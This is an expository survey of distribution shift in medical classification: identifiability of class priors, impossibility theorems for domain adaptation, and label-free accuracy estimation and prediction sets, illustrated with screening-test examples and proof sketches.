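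Many medical records also mix causes and effects of the label. Smoking, for example, can cause lung disease, which can cause a cough. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) treats the two kinds of input separately, but requires the user to know which is which. It describes covariate shift as an untestable assumption that itself implies something about causes. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) finds that without knowledge of which inputs are causes and which are effects, both conditional distributions may change, and the joint distribution of features and labels in the target is no longer identifiable.

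### Weaker assumptions that still identify the priors

Two papers from 2025 let some class-conditional distributions change while keeping the target priors identifiable. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, assume that

q(x|y) = h(x) p(x|y)

for every class, with the same function h. They motivate this general conditional shift with COVID-19, after which the symptoms of patients with a known disease might have a different distribution. They prove that unlabeled inputs identify both h and the target distribution if the source class-conditional distributions are linearly independent and every class occurs in the target.

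Tasche called this assumption identical density ratios. In the example with three readings, h is the last row of the table (0.96, 1.17 and 0.92). Maximum likelihood is more robust than its usual justification suggests, because the equation it solves for π under label shift also holds under identical density ratios. It gives 47.4% under either assumption. Tasche's 2026 paper shows that the probabilities for individual patients are also the same under both.

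However, the common factor is a strong requirement. If a cough becomes twice as common among influenza patients, it must also become twice as common among everyone else. The mild variant in the screening example violates this requirement because it affects only the diseased patients. Identification also depends on the assumption being true, because covariate shift still fits the inputs exactly and gives a different prevalence.

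Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, take a different approach. They single out some of the inputs, called z, such as age or sex, and assume that the remaining inputs x keep their distribution within each combination of label and z:

q(x|y, z) = p(x|y, z).

The prevalence at each value of z may change. They call this conditional probability shift. It amounts to label shift within each group, so the usual correction applies group by group:

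q(y|x, z) ∝ p(y|x, z) · q(y|z) / p(y|z).

In their illustration, a disease affects 20% of younger people and 40% of older people in the source, and 10% and 50% in the target. The groups are the same size, so overall prevalence stays at 30%. If the screening test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both groups, 30.5% of all results are positive before and after the change, so an operator who looks only at the total would miss the change. But the share of positive results falls from 22% to 13.5% among younger people and rises from 39% to 47.5% among older people. Applying the label-shift formula within each group recovers the correct prevalence.

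When z has many values, estimating each group separately would require too much data, so Teisseyre and Mielniczuk add a regression model for how the class probabilities depend on z. They tested the method on records from 33,166 intensive-care patients, using resampling to create the shift. In one experiment, 5% of patients in both age groups had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in the source data, but 75% of the older patients had it in the target data. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 50.8% without correction, 62.6% with maximum likelihood under label shift, and 79.6% with the new method. They designed the resampling to satisfy the assumption, so these results do not show how the method performs when the assumption fails. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave open how to choose z from data and how robust the method is to small violations of the assumption.

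Conditional probability shift is a special case of sparse joint shift, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which also lets the distribution of z change. Tasche points out that sparse joint shift provides a check on ordinary label shift. Under label shift, estimating the prevalence within each group and combining the results must give the same answer as estimating it from the pooled data. In the hidden-age example, if the hospital had recorded age, the combined estimate would be the correct 42%, compared with 50% from the pooled data, so the check would reject label shift.

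The check still depends on sensitivity and specificity staying the same within each group. It would not detect the new form of the disease in the original screening example, because the joint distribution of blood values and age stays the same, whichever ages the new form affects.

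## Proofs that unlabeled target inputs are not enough to learn from

Each of these assumptions gives the operator a formula to apply. A learning algorithm might work without a formula by training on the labeled source cases and the unlabeled target inputs together to find what they have in common. Computer scientists call this task domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can do it reliably under some of the field's most common assumptions, however much data it receives.

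### What counts as learning

In their model, the learner receives n labeled cases drawn from p(x, y) and m unlabeled inputs drawn from q(x), and returns a two-class classifier h. The target error, err_q(h), is the probability that h mislabels a case from the target, and err_p(h) is the same probability for the source.

In this model, the learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its target error is at most ε above that of the best classifier in H, a class such as all possible cutoffs on a blood value. An assumption about the source and target suffices for learning if a single algorithm succeeds for every source-target pair that satisfies it, with sample sizes that depend only on ε and δ.

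This definition misses some kinds of harm. In the screening example where 40% of diseased patients look healthy, the test's error rises from 5.9% to 16.7%. But no other rule based on the test result has a lower error in that target, so a learner that returned the test unchanged would count as successful.

### Distance between inputs and joint error

Two quantities appear in the theorems. The distance between the input distributions is

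d_H = max |p(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − q(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|,

where the maximum is over all pairs h and h′ in H. Two cutoffs disagree only about patients whose values lie between them. For cutoffs, d_H is therefore the largest difference between source and target in the share of patients within any one range of values. (The 2010 paper multiplies this quantity by two.) An operator can estimate d_H from unlabeled inputs.

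The joint error is the lowest total error that a single classifier in H can achieve on both distributions:

λ = min [err_p(h) + err_q(h)].

A small λ means that some classifier works well in both places. Calculating it requires target labels.

Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the bound that connects them. For every h in H,

err_q(h) ≤ err_p(h) + d_H + λ.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

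1. If h is wrong about a target case, then either h* is also wrong or h and h* disagree. So err_q(h) is at most err_q(h*) plus the probability that they disagree in the target.
2. By the definition of d_H, they disagree in the target at most d_H more often than in the source.
3. If they disagree about a source case, one of them is wrong, so they disagree in the source with probability at most err_p(h) + err_p(h*).
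4. Adding these up gives err_p(h) + d_H + err_p(h*) + err_q(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

The best source classifier in H has a source error of at most λ, because h* does. If H is not too flexible, a learner with enough source data can come close to that error, and its target error is then at most about 2λ + d_H. With λ = 2% and d_H = 1%, this bound is 5%.

In the screening example, the inputs have not changed, so d_H = 0. With the test result as the only input, λ is 5.9% + 16.7%, or 22.6%. The bound limits the target error to 28.5%, and the actual error is 16.7%. If the disease had stayed the same, the inputs would have been the same but λ would have been 11.8%.

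### Odd and even points

Ben-David and colleagues show that a small distance is not enough, even together with covariate shift. Their construction places source and target inputs at alternating points on a line. For example, suppose one laboratory rounds a blood value to odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, and another rounds it to even numbers from 0 to 1,998. The source patients come from the first laboratory and are all healthy. The target patients come from the second and all have the disease. Within each group, every possible reading is equally common. H contains the rules that classify a patient as diseased when the reading is below some cutoff.

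Any range of readings contains almost as many odd numbers as even ones, so d_H is only 0.001. Covariate shift holds because no reading occurs in both laboratories, so none can have different labels in the two. But a cutoff at 0 classifies every source patient correctly and every target patient incorrectly. Raising the cutoff removes errors on target patients at the same rate as it adds errors on source patients, so λ is 0.999.

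Theorem 2 shows that a learner cannot avoid this failure by using the target inputs more cleverly. It adds another target with the same even readings, where everyone is healthy.

1. The source sample and the target inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so the learner cannot tell the two targets apart.
2. Whatever classifier it returns, each even reading gets the wrong label in exactly one of the two targets. The two target errors therefore sum to one.
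3. For every possible data set, at least one of the errors is 1/2 or more. So for at least one target, the learner has an error of 1/2 or more with probability at least 1/2.

H contains a perfect classifier for each target, since a cutoff at 0 diagnoses nobody and a cutoff at 2,000 diagnoses everybody. The learner fails only because it can't tell which one to use. The argument holds for samples of any size, and Ben-David and colleagues state that it extends to randomized algorithms.

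### When reweighting helps and when it hurts

The standard correction for covariate shift gives each source case the weight q(x) / p(x), so that the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues describe two targets, one on which this correction succeeds completely and another on which it fails completely.

Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their label is 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The target inputs are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1. As before, H contains the rules that give label 1 below some cutoff.

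Without reweighting, the best cutoff for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the inputs. Reweighting leaves only the source cases above 0.9, which all have label 1, so the best cutoff moves to 1. Which of these is better depends on the target labels:

| | All target labels are 1 | All target labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Target error without reweighting | 100% | 0% |
| Target error with reweighting | 0% | 100% |
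| Distance d_H | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Joint error λ | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Covariate shift holds only in the first target. An operator who knew it held should reweight, but the learner's data are the same in both targets, so the learner cannot confirm the assumption from them.

Theorem 1 modifies this example so that covariate shift holds in both targets. Above 0.9, the source inputs occupy only odd points and the target inputs only even points. The source labels there are still 1, and the target labels are either all 1 or all 0. Narrowing the intervals can make λ arbitrarily small. The learner still receives the same data for both targets, and its two errors still sum to one.

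Together with the bound above, the theorems settle which pairs of assumptions suffice:

| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee learning? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small d_H | No, by Theorem 2 |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No, by Theorem 1 |
| Small d_H and small λ | Yes, if H is not too flexible |

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace either of the other two assumptions and is redundant when both hold. Those two are sufficient together, but one of them involves λ, which an operator cannot check without target labels.

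### The same argument for targets that pass a consistency test

Both proofs rely on target inputs that never occur in the source. If every source reading is odd, no mixture of source classes can produce an even reading. An operator who looked at individual readings could therefore reject label shift after the first target patient. A test based on cumulative distributions would probably miss the change, because the largest gap between the source and target cumulative distributions is 0.001.

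Ben-David and colleagues remark that their examples would demonstrate the same thing if the missing points had a very small probability in the source. But this change would weaken the theorems, because a large enough source sample would then include some even readings with their labels, and under covariate shift those labels would identify the real target.

The argument needs a different pair of targets to cover invisible shifts. Both targets have the same inputs, which can follow any mixture of the source class-conditional distributions. Label shift holds in target A. In target B, every patient has the opposite label from the one in target A, which is the class swap described earlier with the screening test.

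1. The inputs have the same distribution in A and B, so a consistency test passes equally often in both, and the learner's data have the same distribution too.
2. Any patient whom a classifier diagnoses correctly in A is one whom it gets wrong in B, and vice versa. Therefore err_A(h) + err_B(h) = 1 for every h.
3. As in Theorem 2, the learner has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 in one of the targets.

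When 47.5% of screening results are positive, the original test misclassifies 7.5% of patients in target A and 92.5% in target B. Reversing every result swaps these error rates, so each target has an accurate classifier. But no learner given only unlabeled target inputs can reliably find it in both. Methods that estimate accuracy from those inputs have the same problem.

If the mixture has the source priors, d_H is zero for every H. The joint error λ is 1 in target B, so assuming a small λ would exclude target B. Assuming covariate shift would also exclude it, because inputs that occur in the source would have to keep their labels. Either assumption has to be justified by something other than the unlabeled data.

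### The amount of data needed when the inputs overlap

If covariate shift holds and every target input also occurs in the source, unlimited source data would reveal the labeling function. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that guarantees under covariate shift require either this kind of overlap or a known form for the labeling function. But Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the amount of data needed can be impractical even with overlap.

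Their theorem makes the problem look very easy. Covariate shift holds, and every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target. The target labels are either all 0 or all 1, and H contains only the two classifiers that give everyone the same label, so d_H is zero. As Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, point out, a single labeled target case would be enough to choose between them. Without one, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

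n + m < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs, called the domain size, and ε + δ is less than 1/2.

The square root arises because the learner needs inputs that appear in both samples. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and half of them have label 1, in no particular pattern. Source inputs are drawn uniformly from the whole million, and target inputs are drawn uniformly from only one of the two halves. The learner must find out which half. A target input that is missing from the source sample barely helps, because its label could be either. With 500 source cases and 500 target inputs, there are 250,000 pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is 0.25. With 5,000 of each, it is 25, which is more than enough to identify the half.

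For patients described by yes-or-no findings, each additional finding doubles the domain size. The table shows the minimum total sample size for ε = δ = 0.1.

| Yes-or-no findings | Domain size | Minimum n + m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 million | About 790 |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 812,000 |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | About 9 × 10¹⁴ |

A clinical record with 100 findings is not unusual, so a guarantee that depends on domain size is useless for most medical data. Real labels usually follow some pattern, and similar patients often have the same diagnosis. A second lower bound in the 2012 paper takes this into account by limiting how quickly labels can change between nearby inputs. For r measurements scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a maximum rate of change L, the required total is at least

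√((L + 1)^r (1 − 2(ε + δ))).

With L = 9 and the same ε and δ, the requirement is about 8 for two measurements but about 77,000 for ten. Smoothness removes the dependence on the number of possible inputs, but the requirement still grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

Ben-David and Urner also show that most of the data can be unlabeled target inputs, which are often cheaper than labeled cases. Their algorithm divides the input space into small boxes, discards source cases in boxes that contain no target inputs, and trains on the rest. If the classes are separated by a margin in the target, the number of labeled cases the algorithm needs depends on the flexibility of H in the usual way. The number of unlabeled inputs it needs grows with the number of boxes. For a margin of 0.1, there are 200 boxes when each input has two measurements and 10¹⁵ when it has ten.

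Under label shift, by contrast, the error bound that Lipton and colleagues proved for black-box shift estimation depends on the number of classes but not on the number of possible inputs, because the method estimates only one weight per class.

### Features trained to look the same

Many domain adaptation methods try to make d_H small by training a neural network to turn inputs into features, called invariant representations, that have the same distribution in the source and the target. The features must also let a classifier keep a low source error. The bound seems to support this approach, because two of its three terms become small.

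Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which learning an invariant representation fails. The source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A rule that gives label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 classifies both the source and target inputs correctly.

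Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input produces features that are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both domains, so they match exactly. But the upper half has label 1 in the source, and the lower half has label 1 in the target. Any classifier's errors on the two distributions therefore sum to one, so a classifier that is perfect in the source is always wrong in the target.

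The transformation has created a shift that unlabeled data cannot reveal. Before it, the source and target inputs did not overlap, and any reasonable consistency test would have rejected label shift. Afterwards, the target features are a mixture of the source classes with equal weights, so the test cannot detect a violation. The distance falls from 1 to 0, and λ rises from 0 to 1. An operator should therefore not test label shift on features that a network has learned to align with the target.

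Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower bound for cases where the class priors differ. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance D, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If D(labels) compares the source and target priors and D(features) compares the distributions of features, then

err_p(h) + err_q(h) ≥ ½ (D(labels) − D(features))²

whenever D(labels) is at least as large as D(features). The proof follows from three comparisons. The classifier's outputs depend only on the features, so their distributions in source and target differ by at most D(features). In each of the two, the distribution of outputs differs from that of the true labels by at most the square root of the error. The triangle inequality therefore gives

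D(labels) ≤ D(features) + √err_p(h) + √err_q(h),

and squaring gives the result.

Suppose the prevalence is 18% in the source and 50% in the target, and the feature distributions match exactly. The lower bound on the total error is then about 4%, but a simpler calculation gives a much higher one. Because the features match, the classifier diagnoses the same share of patients in both places. Its error in each place is at least the difference between that share and the prevalence there. These two differences sum to at least 32 percentage points, so the total error is at least 32%. Matching the features is therefore a poor response to ordinary label shift, where the overall feature distribution should change along with the priors.

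Neither calculation reflects a change that leaves the priors the same. In the example with the shifted intervals, both classes have a prior of 50%, so the lower bound is zero even though the errors sum to one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their bound is not necessarily the tightest.

Zhao and colleagues also propose an upper bound that replaces λ with a measure of how much the source and target labeling rules differ. This term is zero under covariate shift, and they infer that matching the input distributions and achieving a low source error are then enough. For this inference to hold, the distance between the input distributions must be measured with a class of classifiers flexible enough to include the labeling rule. The odd and even readings don't contradict the inference, because such a class can separate them, which makes the distance 1 instead of 0.001.

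Zhao and colleagues tested a popular method of this kind, the domain adversarial neural network, by transferring digit classifiers between collections of images with different class frequencies. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, although the experiment does not separate the effect of different class frequencies from other effects of long training. The researchers needed target labels to see the peak, so an operator without such labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

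### Why adaptation often works anyway

Domain adaptation often succeeds, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge, both in machine learning and in the natural learning of animals and humans. Their theorems are compatible with this success because they show that every learner fails on at least one target, without establishing how common such targets are.

A worst-case standard can favour bad decisions. A hospital that tossed a coin for each diagnosis would have a 50% error in both target A and target B, which is the best guarantee available across the pair. But if the hospital considers label shift 99% likely and the class swap 1% likely, keeping the screening test gives an expected error of about 8.4%, so it should keep the test. The 1% figure has to come from medical knowledge.

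*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, by Dong, Liu and Mao, builds such probabilities into the theory. It measures how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen both samples, and proves that this uncertainty sets a lower bound on any learner's error. By this measure, a task is hard only if the alternatives that fit the data are reasonably probable. The result still depends on the probabilities chosen beforehand.

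Other theorems guarantee success. Ben-David describes one for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each target input the label of the most similar source case, without using any target inputs for training. The theorem requires covariate shift, sufficient overlap, and labels that rarely change between similar inputs. The method's error is then at most about twice the lowest possible error, plus terms for how abruptly the labels change and for the limited sample. With n source cases and r measurements per case, the sample term shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(r+1)), so halving it takes eight times as many cases with two measurements and 2,048 times as many with ten.

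*A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) states what successful transfer requires without assuming covariate shift. It takes every classifier whose source error is within ε of the best in H and measures how far the highest target error among them is above the best target error. If this gap is small, a learner can train on the source alone. After a class swap the gap is large, because the best source classifier is the worst one for the target.

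For some tasks, experts can judge whether the necessary assumptions are reasonable. Ben-David considers covariate shift plausible for labeling parts of speech, because a word in a given context should have the same grammatical role in different kinds of text. The assumption is less plausible for diagnosis after the reference standard changes.

Successful experiments provide similarly limited evidence. *Domain Adaptation in Highly Imbalanced and Overlapping Datasets* (Ber and Haramaty, 2020) reports high-quality results on data sets generated from electronic health records, using a method designed for both label shift and conditional shift. These results show that the method can work on medical data. Whether it will work at another hospital depends on whether the diseases and diagnostic procedures there have changed in the ways the method allows.

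## Accuracy estimates and prediction sets made without target labels

An operator who cannot adapt a classifier to the target might settle for estimating how accurate it still is, so that the hospital knows when to stop using it. Another option is to return several possible diagnoses for uncertain cases, chosen so that the right one is usually among them. Many methods are said to do one or the other with only labeled source cases and unlabeled target inputs.

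### When the inputs determine accuracy

Garg and colleagues (2022) proved that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier. Suppose the operator knows p(x, y) and q(x) exactly and makes some assumption about the shift. By their Proposition 1, the two distributions and the assumption determine the accuracy of every possible classifier if and only if they are consistent with exactly one labeling rule q(y|x).

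If only one labeling rule is possible, the error of a classifier f is

err_q(f) = Σ_x q(x) [1 − q(f(x)|x)],

and the operator knows everything on the right-hand side. For the converse, suppose that two labeling rules, q(y|x) and q′(y|x), both fit, and that they differ on some inputs that occur in the target. With two classes, the proof constructs a classifier whose accuracy the operator cannot know.

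1. Let f output 0 wherever q(1|x) is greater than q′(1|x), and 1 wherever it is smaller. Where the two rules agree, f can output either.
2. Wherever the rules differ, f outputs the label that is less probable under q than under q′.
3. The error of f is therefore higher under q than under q′, by Σ_x q(x) |q(1|x) − q′(1|x)|.
4. The operator's data are the same under both rules, so no method can return the right error for both.

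In the blood test with three readings, disease is more probable at every reading if 40% of diseased patients look healthy than if nothing has changed. The classifier from the proof therefore predicts disease for every patient, and its accuracy is 18% in the unchanged target and 30% in the changed one.

The proposition covers all classifiers at once, but a narrower assumption may be enough for a particular classifier. If a hospital knew that 79.8% of positive screening results and 97.7% of negative ones were still correct, it could calculate the test's accuracy from the share of positive results. It would not need to know how the disease varied among patients with the same result.

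Without any assumption, the accuracy on the target could be anything from 0% to 100%, as the screening test showed. A labeling rule that makes the classifier's output correct with probability a at every input gives a target on which the accuracy is a. For the screening test with 20.3% positive results, an accuracy of 70% under this rule corresponds to a prevalence of 38.1%, which is consistent with the inputs.

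Even knowing the true prevalence would not determine the test's accuracy. Suppose an independent survey finds that 30% of target patients have the disease, while 20.3% test positive. The test is 90.3% accurate if everyone who tests positive has the disease, and 49.7% accurate if none of them do.

The missing information is the prevalence among patients with each result. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, uses this to connect three problems: estimating prevalence, estimating accuracy, and calibration, which means adjusting a classifier's probabilities to match the true frequencies. For two classes, he proves that a perfect method for any one of them would solve the other two. For example, a method that gave the exact prevalence in any group of patients could be applied separately to those with positive and negative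 results, and

accuracy = q(ŷ=1) × prevalence among positives + q(ŷ=0) × (1 − prevalence among negatives).

An operator who cannot identify prevalence therefore gains nothing by switching to one of the other two problems.

### Knowing that the shift is one of two kinds

Under the conditions described earlier, label shift and covariate shift each allow only one labeling rule consistent with the available data, so either assumption makes accuracy identifiable. The operator can estimate accuracy on the target data by counting the classifier's mistakes on labeled source cases, weighted according to whichever assumption holds.

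Garg and colleagues derive as a corollary that if an operator knows either label shift or covariate shift holds, but not which, no method can estimate accuracy correctly in both cases. The same data can be consistent with two different accuracies. For example, when 47.5% of screening results are positive, accuracy is 92.5% under label shift and 89.2% under covariate shift.

The paper's example uses two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different means. The paper claims that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier, but a sign error in the derivation makes this claim too strong. If the classes are equally common in the source, a cutoff halfway between the means has the same error under both assumptions, whatever the target priors. The corollary still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

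### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest estimator of accuracy is average confidence, which is the classifier's highest predicted probability averaged over the target inputs. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right in the source, average confidence gives the correct accuracy under covariate shift. But neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the estimate is often too high.

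Garg and colleagues proposed a method that counts confident predictions instead of averaging their probabilities. They call it average thresholded confidence, or ATC.

1. Choose a confidence score, such as the highest predicted probability. An alternative is negative entropy, which is high when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class.
2. Run the classifier on labeled source cases that it did not see in training, and calculate its error rate.
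3. Find the threshold t for which the share of source cases with a score below t equals that error rate.
4. Run the classifier on the unlabeled target inputs. The share with a score below t is the estimated target error.

The cases below ATC's threshold can differ from the ones the classifier gets wrong. Suppose 59 of 1,000 source patients fall below the threshold because their screening values are near the cutoff. The test is right about 32 of them and wrong about 27, and it is also wrong about 32 of the other 941 patients. Its error rate is (27 + 32) / 1,000, or 5.9%, which equals the share of patients below the threshold. ATC works here because the 32 correct results below the threshold balance the 32 mistakes above it.

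In any target,

true error − estimated error = q(wrong, score ≥ t) − q(correct, score < t),

because mistakes below the threshold count towards both errors and cancel. ATC is therefore accurate when confident mistakes are as common as correct results with low confidence. Checking this balance in the target requires labels.

After the invisible shift in the original screening example, 59 of every 1,000 patients still have values near the cutoff, so ATC again estimates an error of 5.9%. The true error is 16.7%, which is higher than the estimate because confident mistakes now outnumber correct but unconfident results by 108 per 1,000 patients. The estimate cannot change, because the threshold comes from the unchanged source data and the target scores have the same distribution as before.

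The same applies when the inputs do change. If prevalence rises to 50% and 40% of diseased patients look healthy, ATC gives the same estimate as it would for a label shift to 30% prevalence.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) states that both average confidence and ATC require covariate shift. ATC can be wrong even under covariate shift. Suppose the share of patients near the cutoff rises from 5.9% to 30%, while the test's error rates stay at 27/59 near the cutoff and 32/941 away from it. The true error is then 0.30 × 27/59 + 0.70 × 32/941, or 16.1%, but ATC estimates 30%.

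Garg and colleagues describe a simple problem in which ATC works. One feature always indicates the right class, another usually does, and the classifier relies on both. It makes mistakes only when the less reliable feature indicates the wrong class. If such cases become more or less common but look the same as before, ATC's estimate converges to the true accuracy. But ATC can overestimate accuracy if the range of the reliable feature shrinks within each class, so the guarantee depends on how the class-conditional distributions change.

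Other estimators depend on different assumptions. Moreo describes LEAP, a 2024 method that assumes label shift and solves a system of linear equations for the number of target cases with each combination of true class and output. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes confidence optimal transport, which compares the classifier's target outputs with the source class frequencies and assumes that those frequencies have hardly changed. In the screening example, the fall in sensitivity violates the first assumption and the rise in prevalence violates the second, but neither method's estimate would change as a result.

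### What the benchmark results cover

ATC did well when Garg and colleagues introduced it and tested it on image and text classifiers. They measured the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested on newly collected photographs and sketches, the gap was 0.8 percentage points for ATC using negative entropy and 6.0 points for average confidence. Both figures were measured after a standard recalibration of the classifier's probabilities on source data.

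The errors were larger when the target contained new kinds of objects within the same classes, as when a classifier learns the class "dog" from some breeds and then encounters others. Across four such data sets, ATC's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 points when the kinds of objects stayed the same. Of the shifts in the benchmark, these most resemble a new form of a disease. However, the images had also changed, so the estimates could at least change in response.

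Garg and colleagues used labeled data from earlier shifts, with familiar kinds of objects, to learn how accuracy falls as average confidence falls. For new kinds of objects in one of the data sets, this reduced the average error of a confidence-based estimator from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was only 10.2 points without any such data.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested ATC with a separate threshold for each class on 197 shifts. Most were artificial corruptions of small photographs, but seven were collections of skin-lesion images from institutions that had not supplied training data. Separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and to 2.9 points when combined with recalibration.

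A large change in class frequencies caused much larger errors. When the target contained only the two classes that had been rarest in training, the average error was 27.0 points for existing methods and 21.7 points for the versions with class-specific settings. One reason is that the true class is unknown, so the settings depend on the predicted class. Label shift changes the share of predictions that are correct within a predicted class, just as a rise in prevalence changes the share of positive screening results that are correct.

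Li and colleagues say they mainly consider acquisition shifts, such as a change of scanner, because these affect performance most directly. Their results support using such estimators to detect failures caused by these shifts. They report no error rate for changes in the disease or the reference standard that do not change the images.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee for every class

A prediction set is a list of labels that a classifier outputs as plausible for a case. The set covers the case if it contains the true label. A common requirement is that the sets cover 90% of all cases, but a method can meet it while covering one class poorly. If 18% of patients have a disease, a method that covers 99% of healthy patients and only 50% of diseased ones still covers 90.2% overall.

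Class-conditional coverage is a stricter requirement. For every class c, the set C(x) must satisfy

q(c ∈ C(x) | y = c) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the permitted share of misses, such as 10%. Returning every label for every patient meets this requirement without any target labels, but such sets are useless for diagnosis. The difficulty lies in keeping them small.

Prediction sets are usually built with a method called conformal prediction. A score s(x, c) measures how poorly an input x fits a class c, for example one minus the predicted probability of that class. The set contains every class whose score is at most a threshold t_c. The best t_c is the smallest threshold that covers 90% of the cases in class c, meaning that their sets include c. With 99 labeled source cases from the class, the operator sets t_c to the 90th smallest of their scores. If target cases from that class follow the same distribution,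 this covers between 90% and 91% of them on average, provided no two scores are equal.

Label shift satisfies that condition, so thresholds from the source remain valid, but an invisible shift can make them fail. The screening test can be treated as a prediction set that contains only "disease" after a positive result and only "healthy" after a negative one. Its coverage of diseased patients is then the test's sensitivity. In the original example, this falls from 90% to 56% while the distribution of the sets stays the same.

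An operator could guard against both possibilities by adding "disease" to the prediction sets of some patients who test negative. To cover 90% of diseased patients in the changed target using only the test result, the operator must add it for a fraction r of negative results, where 0.56 + 0.44r = 0.90. This gives r ≈ 77%, or about 62 extra labels per 100 patients, none of which are needed if the disease has not changed.

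### The price of covering two possible targets

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, a July 2026 preprint by Han, Qu and colleagues, proves that this drawback arises very generally. Its Proposition 2 starts from a distribution of target inputs q(x) and two separate input regions, A and B. Let t_B be the threshold that would cover 90% of class c if the class's cases followed the distribution of inputs in region B. Every input in A has a score for class c at least some fixed amount above t_B.

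The proof compares two targets with these inputs. In the narrow target, class c occurs only in region B. The wide target has the same class c cases in region B, but every case in region A also belongs to class c. Let a be the probability of region A, and μ the probability that a case lies in region B and belongs to class c.

1. In the narrow target, the best threshold for class c is t_B.
2. In the wide target, a share a / (a + μ) of class c lies in region A. If this share exceeds α, the threshold t_B misses too many cases, and the right threshold is higher.
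3. A method without target labels produces the same sets, with the same probabilities, in both targets.
4. To be valid in the wide target, the method may miss class c in at most α(a + μ) of all cases. Even if every miss occurs in region A, it must still include c for inputs in region A with a total probability of at least a − α(a + μ).
5. In the narrow target, no case in region A belongs to class c. Removing c from those sets would make them smaller without reducing coverage.

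Any method that covers every class in both targets therefore returns at least

β = a − α(a + μ)

more labels per case in the narrow target than the best method for that target. For example, suppose region A contains 12% of patients, another 18% are diseased patients in region B, and α is 10%. The method must then add "disease" to the sets of at least three-quarters of the patients in region A, at a cost of 9 unnecessary labels per 100 patients overall.

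The result applies to randomized methods and to methods that do not use thresholds. It does not rule out small, valid sets under covariate shift or label shift, since either assumption would exclude some of the possible targets. Han and colleagues also simulated 180 pairs of indistinguishable targets. The sets were identical within every pair, and the penalty matched the theoretical value to within 0.006. The simulation confirms the algebra but does not show how often such pairs arise in practice.

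### Average coverage on real shifts

Han and colleagues also measured coverage on real data, aiming for 90%. They compared one threshold shared by all classes with a separate threshold for each class, calculating both from source labels alone. Three experiments used models that recognise human actions from joint movements. Their targets contained different people, different camera views, or recordings from another sensor. Three others used image classifiers. In one, the target was noisy photographs. In the other two, the source was clip art or sketches and the target was real photographs.

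They repeated each experiment with ten random divisions of the data and averaged each class's coverage before finding the worst class.

| Change from source to target | Classes | Average coverage, shared threshold | Worst class, shared threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Labels per set, shared / separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.9 / 4.7 |
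| New camera views | 60 | 92.4% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 4.2 / 5.2 |
| New sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| Added image noise | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.6 / 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.6 / 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9 / 13.9 |

The gap between average coverage and coverage for a single class was largest when the images changed from clip art to photographs. The prediction sets contained the right label 98.1% of the time on average, but only 19.2% of the time for one class. An operator who checked only the average, even with target labels, would have concluded that the sets were more reliable than required.

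The shift may not have caused that failure, because a shared threshold does not guarantee 90% coverage for each class even in the source. Separate thresholds do guarantee this in the source, so their column is better evidence of damage from the shift. By that measure, the change from clip art to photographs did little harm, while the new sensor and the change from sketches to photographs did a great deal.

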